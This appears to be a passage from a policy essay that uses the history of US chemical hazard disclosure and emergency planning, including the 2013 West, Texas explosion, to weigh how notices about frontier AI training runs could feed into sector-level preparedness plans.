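In December 1984 a toxic gas, methyl isocyanate, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. It killed more than 3,000 people and injured more than 100,000, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Assessment of the Incentives Created by Public Disclosure of Off-Site Consequence Analysis* (2000). The next year, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia put 134 people in hospital. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA)*, Bhopal led many members of Congress to support new legislation, and Congress passed the Act in 1986.

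The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) describes how the Act works in CSB's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016). Plants have to report four main kinds of information:

| What the plant reports | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of an "extremely hazardous substance" | It holds one of 355 substances above a set amount, from 1 to 10,000 pounds | State commission and local committee |
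| Inventory of hazardous chemicals | Every year, for most chemicals if it holds at least 10,000 pounds | State commission, local committee and fire department |
| Accidental release | Immediately, if the release exceeds a set amount | State and local officials |
| Routine emissions of toxic chemicals | Every year, for certain plants | EPA, which publishes them |

Plant operators report substances they already hold, so officials learn of the danger after it arises but before it causes an accident. Such reporting is more like telling officials about a finished AI model than about a planned training run.

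The Act also requires the recipients to plan for emergencies. States created about 3,500 planning districts, each with a committee that must include elected officials, police, firefighters, health professionals, companies, community groups and journalists. Each committee must write an emergency plan and review it every year. The plan must name a coordinator, explain how to estimate who a leak would reach, set out evacuation routes, and schedule training and exercises. By contrast, Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires a developer to send a notice but doesn't require anyone to write a plan for hospitals or banks.

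Anyone can ask to see the inventories. According to EPA's *What is EPCRA?*, a plant can keep a chemical's identity secret if it justifies the secrecy to the agency. It can also ask officials not to tell the public where on the site it stores a chemical, but the fire department can still demand the location and inspect the site.

### Worst-case scenarios and the fear of terrorism

The 1986 Act prepared communities for accidents but did nothing directly to prevent them. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require risk management plans from the most dangerous plants, and the first plans were due in 1999. James Belke, an EPA official, said that the rule covered 140 toxic or flammable substances and that about 15,000 plants had filed a plan by the end of 2000 (Belke 2000). A plan describes how the plant prevents accidents and would respond to one, and lists its accidents over the past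 five years. It also estimates how many people a worst-case release could harm, but not how likely that release is.

EPA chose to rely partly on publicity instead of telling plants exactly which precautions to take. It intended to post each plant's plan on the internet, where residents could compare their local plant with others. Critics warned that terrorists could search the same database for the deadliest targets. EPA agreed to keep the worst-case scenarios offline, but officials then worried that freedom of information law would force the agency to release them electronically.

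In August 1999 Congress temporarily exempted the scenarios from that law and told the president to weigh the risk of terrorism against the benefits of disclosure. Under the compromise rules that followed a year later, people could read the scenarios on paper in official reading rooms, for up to ten plants a month located anywhere in the country. They could take notes but not make copies.

Residents could therefore still learn about their own plant, but only by making a trip. EPA had found in 2000 that people rarely asked for information held on paper. Local planning committees together received about 3,500 requests a year, roughly one per committee and one for every 160 plants that had to report. People were at least 250 times more likely to look at similar data on Scorecard, a website that ranked plants and explained the health effects of their emissions. EPA also noted that skilled and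 motivated people could work out the scenarios from other public data. Ordinary residents were unlikely to do this, so the restrictions may have kept more residents than terrorists from learning the scenarios.

The 1999 law let state and local officials obtain the scenarios and discuss them with the public, and it punished only wilful disclosure of restricted material. But many officials refused to do either because they feared breaking the law by accident. Confidential training notices could have the same effect. A cyber agency that isn't sure what it may tell a hospital might tell it nothing, so any secrecy rule should state what recipients may pass on.

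The dispute over access has continued. EPA strengthened the risk management rules in 2024, then removed a public data tool without notice after President Trump returned to office, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA, “Common Sense” is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters*. The advocacy group opposes changes EPA proposed in February 2026, which would revise the 2024 provisions on public information and on notifying communities and emergency responders, among others (EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, 2026). The law firm Spencer Fane wrote in August that the proposal was meant to reduce regulatory burdens and that EPA expected to finish the rule later in the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). EPA does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December.

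### Whether disclosure made people safer

The 1986 Act's best-known success concerns routine pollution. After companies began reporting their toxic emissions under the Act, the reported total fell by 43 per cent from 1988, while industrial production rose by 28 per cent. EPA partly credits newspapers and campaigners who used the figures to embarrass polluters, though it accepts that other factors probably contributed. This is reasonable evidence that publicity can change a company's behaviour. It provides little evidence about preparedness, because companies cut their own pollution and nobody else had to make a plan.

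Accidents are harder to study because they are rare. Plants covered by the risk management rule reported about 1,900 serious accidents between mid-1994 and mid-1999. The accidents killed 33 people and injured 8,300. With about 15,000 plants covered, each plant had an average of one serious accident every 40 years, so researchers need data from thousands of plants to detect a change.

*Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule* (Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues, 2007) compares the five-year accident histories in the plans that 10,446 plants filed in 1999–2000 and again in 2004–2005. The accident rate fell significantly, even though the plants held more hazardous chemicals relative to the legal thresholds. But the number of accidents with consequences outside the plant did not fall. Most of the improvement came from fewer accidents that injured employees and contractors.

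The rule may have made work at these plants safer, but the study had no comparison group of plants outside the rule, so the accident rate might have fallen anyway. The rule also required prevention programmes, and the government restricted access to the worst-case scenarios for most of the period. Disclosure may therefore have had little to do with the improvement. Accidents with consequences outside the plant also don't measure preparedness well, because they include accidents that led to evacuations, and a well-prepared town might evacuate more people.

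The number of plants filing fell by 20 per cent between the two rounds, from 15,145 to 12,065. Kleindorfer and colleagues attribute much of the fall to companies that cut their stocks below the threshold or switched to safer substances, such as water treatment works that stopped using chlorine gas. They caution that some plants may have failed to file. Halving a plant's chlorine stock makes its neighbours safer even if the motive is to avoid paperwork, but a developer that keeps a training run just below a compute threshold may still produce a dangerous model.

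EPA concluded in 2000 that public access to the scenarios would probably reduce the number and severity of accidents. This was a forecast based largely on experience with routine emissions, and EPA was assessing its own programme. Neither EPA's assessment nor the main findings from Kleindorfer and colleagues show that fire departments that received more information were better prepared. A comparable study of AI would be even harder because only a few companies carry out frontier training runs.

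### The explosion at West, Texas

On 17 April 2013 a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company in West, a Texas town of about 2,800 people. Roughly 20 minutes after the first report, about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, exploded. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders. It injured more than 260 others and damaged over 150 buildings outside the plant, including three schools and a nursing home.

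CSB found that the company had disclosed the ammonium nitrate before the explosion. The plant also held anhydrous ammonia, another fertiliser, which can escape as a toxic cloud. Officials and firefighters treated the two substances differently:

| | Ammonia | Ammonium nitrate |
|---|---|---|
| Amount the company reported | 34,000 pounds | 80,000 to 120,000 pounds |
| "Extremely hazardous" under the 1986 Act | Yes | No |
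| Covered by the risk management rule | Yes | No |
| In the annual inventories for 2000–2012 | Every year | Only in 2012 |
| In the county's emergency plan | No | No |
| Firefighters held drills for it at the plant | Some | None |

The company sent its inventories to the town's volunteer fire department, the county planning committee and the state health department. Each annual inventory covers the previous calendar year, so the 2012 report may have arrived only weeks or months before the explosion. A firefighter would still have had time to visit the plant and ask what would happen if the building caught fire.

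The county committee left the plant out of its plan because it thought an exemption for fertiliser sold to farmers applied, and it reported that the state commission agreed. CSB says this was wrong, because the exemption never covered emergency planning for ammonia and didn't cover fertilisers that a shop blended itself, as this one did. Even read correctly, the law didn't require the committee to plan for ammonium nitrate, which wasn't on the list that triggers planning. However, the county's own plan was supposed to include any plant with more than 10,000 pounds of a hazardous chemical. A conversation between the committee and the company might have cleared up the mistake, but CSB found no record of the company attending a committee meeting in more than 21 years.

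Some of the firefighters knew that the plant held ammonium nitrate, but they did not expect it to explode. The 349-page Texas manual for training firefighters to handle hazardous materials mentioned ammonium nitrate only twice, in lists of hazard classes. One manufacturer's safety sheet warned that it could detonate if heated in a confined space, but CSB found no record that the firefighters consulted the sheet. Several of the plant's employees did not know about the danger either.

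Notice therefore reached people who could have acted, unlike Norway's warning about its rocket in 1995. It still failed because the recipients could not tell from a chemical's name and weight what it could do, and they had no plan that would have made up for not knowing. CSB thinks fewer people would probably have died if everyone had evacuated at the first sign of fire. Twenty minutes was too little time to research an unfamiliar chemical, but a crew that had already decided to withdraw from this kind of fire could have got away.

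Firefighters and employees knew more about the dangers of ammonia, and CSB attributes this to the risk management rule, which made the company plan for a leak. That may be partly right, but CSB found no evidence that the company shared its plan with the fire department or the committee, and firefighters in a farming town might have known about ammonia anyway. The comparison is stronger evidence that a duty to plan changes what a company does than that it prepares the neighbours.

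After the explosion, CSB asked EPA to add ammonium nitrate to the risk management rule and to send committees yearly guidance on using the inventories in training and drills. In 2014 EPA held 32 workshops for planning committees in Texas and four nearby states, attended by 1,340 people. In October 2015, 40 plants in Texas stored the type of ammonium nitrate that exploded in West, and 48 per cent of them were within half a mile of a school, nursing home or hospital.

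### Who would do the committee's job for AI

Experts knew the dangers of ammonium nitrate long before the 2013 explosion in West, Texas, because it had destroyed much of the port at Texas City in 1947. Someone only had to pass this knowledge on. Before a new AI model is trained, there may be no such knowledge to pass on. Engineers can estimate how far chlorine from a given tank would spread in given weather, but nobody has a similar formula for estimating the number of vulnerable hospitals from a model's FLOP count.

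The harm is also much less local. A chemical plant mainly threatens the people who live near it, so it makes sense for a county committee to do the planning. A model trained in Texas could help someone attack a bank in Portugal. If thousands of local committees each interpreted the same capability forecast, they would duplicate each other's work, and most would lack the expertise to do it. Planning by sector would make more sense, with separate groups for hospitals, banks, water companies and schools.

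Some existing bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, the European Commission and the American clearinghouse for software repairs, could do part of the committee's job. None of them is responsible for all of it, which includes turning a notice into instructions for particular organisations, practising those instructions, and finding out whether anyone can carry them out. A national cyber agency is probably the best choice for hacking, because it already advises hospitals and companies on security. It would be a poor choice for deciding how schools should adapt their examinations or how doctors should watch for an engineered disease. Education and health ministries would need to decide those things, using forecasts that the cyber agency or a testing institute had put into plain language.

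Timing would matter more than it does for chemicals. A fertiliser store may stand in the same place for fifty years, but in the example run the developer releases its model 150 days after pretraining begins. If a planning group met four times a year, as the committee covering West did, it might not discuss a notice for three months, which would leave about 60 days to act. The group should therefore write most of its plan before any notice arrives, and base it on abilities instead of particular models. For example, if a developer estimates at least a one-in-five chance that its model will cross a cyber threshold, the plan could require every hospital to install its overdue security updates within 30 days and report back.

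Hospitals would also need money for staff and practice. CSB found that fire departments more often spent grants on equipment than on training. Anthropic's programme for defenders similarly put far more into free use of its model than into repairs. An annual exercise would be a cheap way to find problems. The agency could send a few hospitals a realistic but fictional notice and check a month later which updates they had installed.

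The planning group would also have to decide which notices to ignore. A hospital that received every notice might get ten a year, most of them about models that required nothing new from it, and its staff would soon stop reading them. An expert body could read all ten and contact the hospital only about the two that required action, though it would sometimes misjudge which ones those were.
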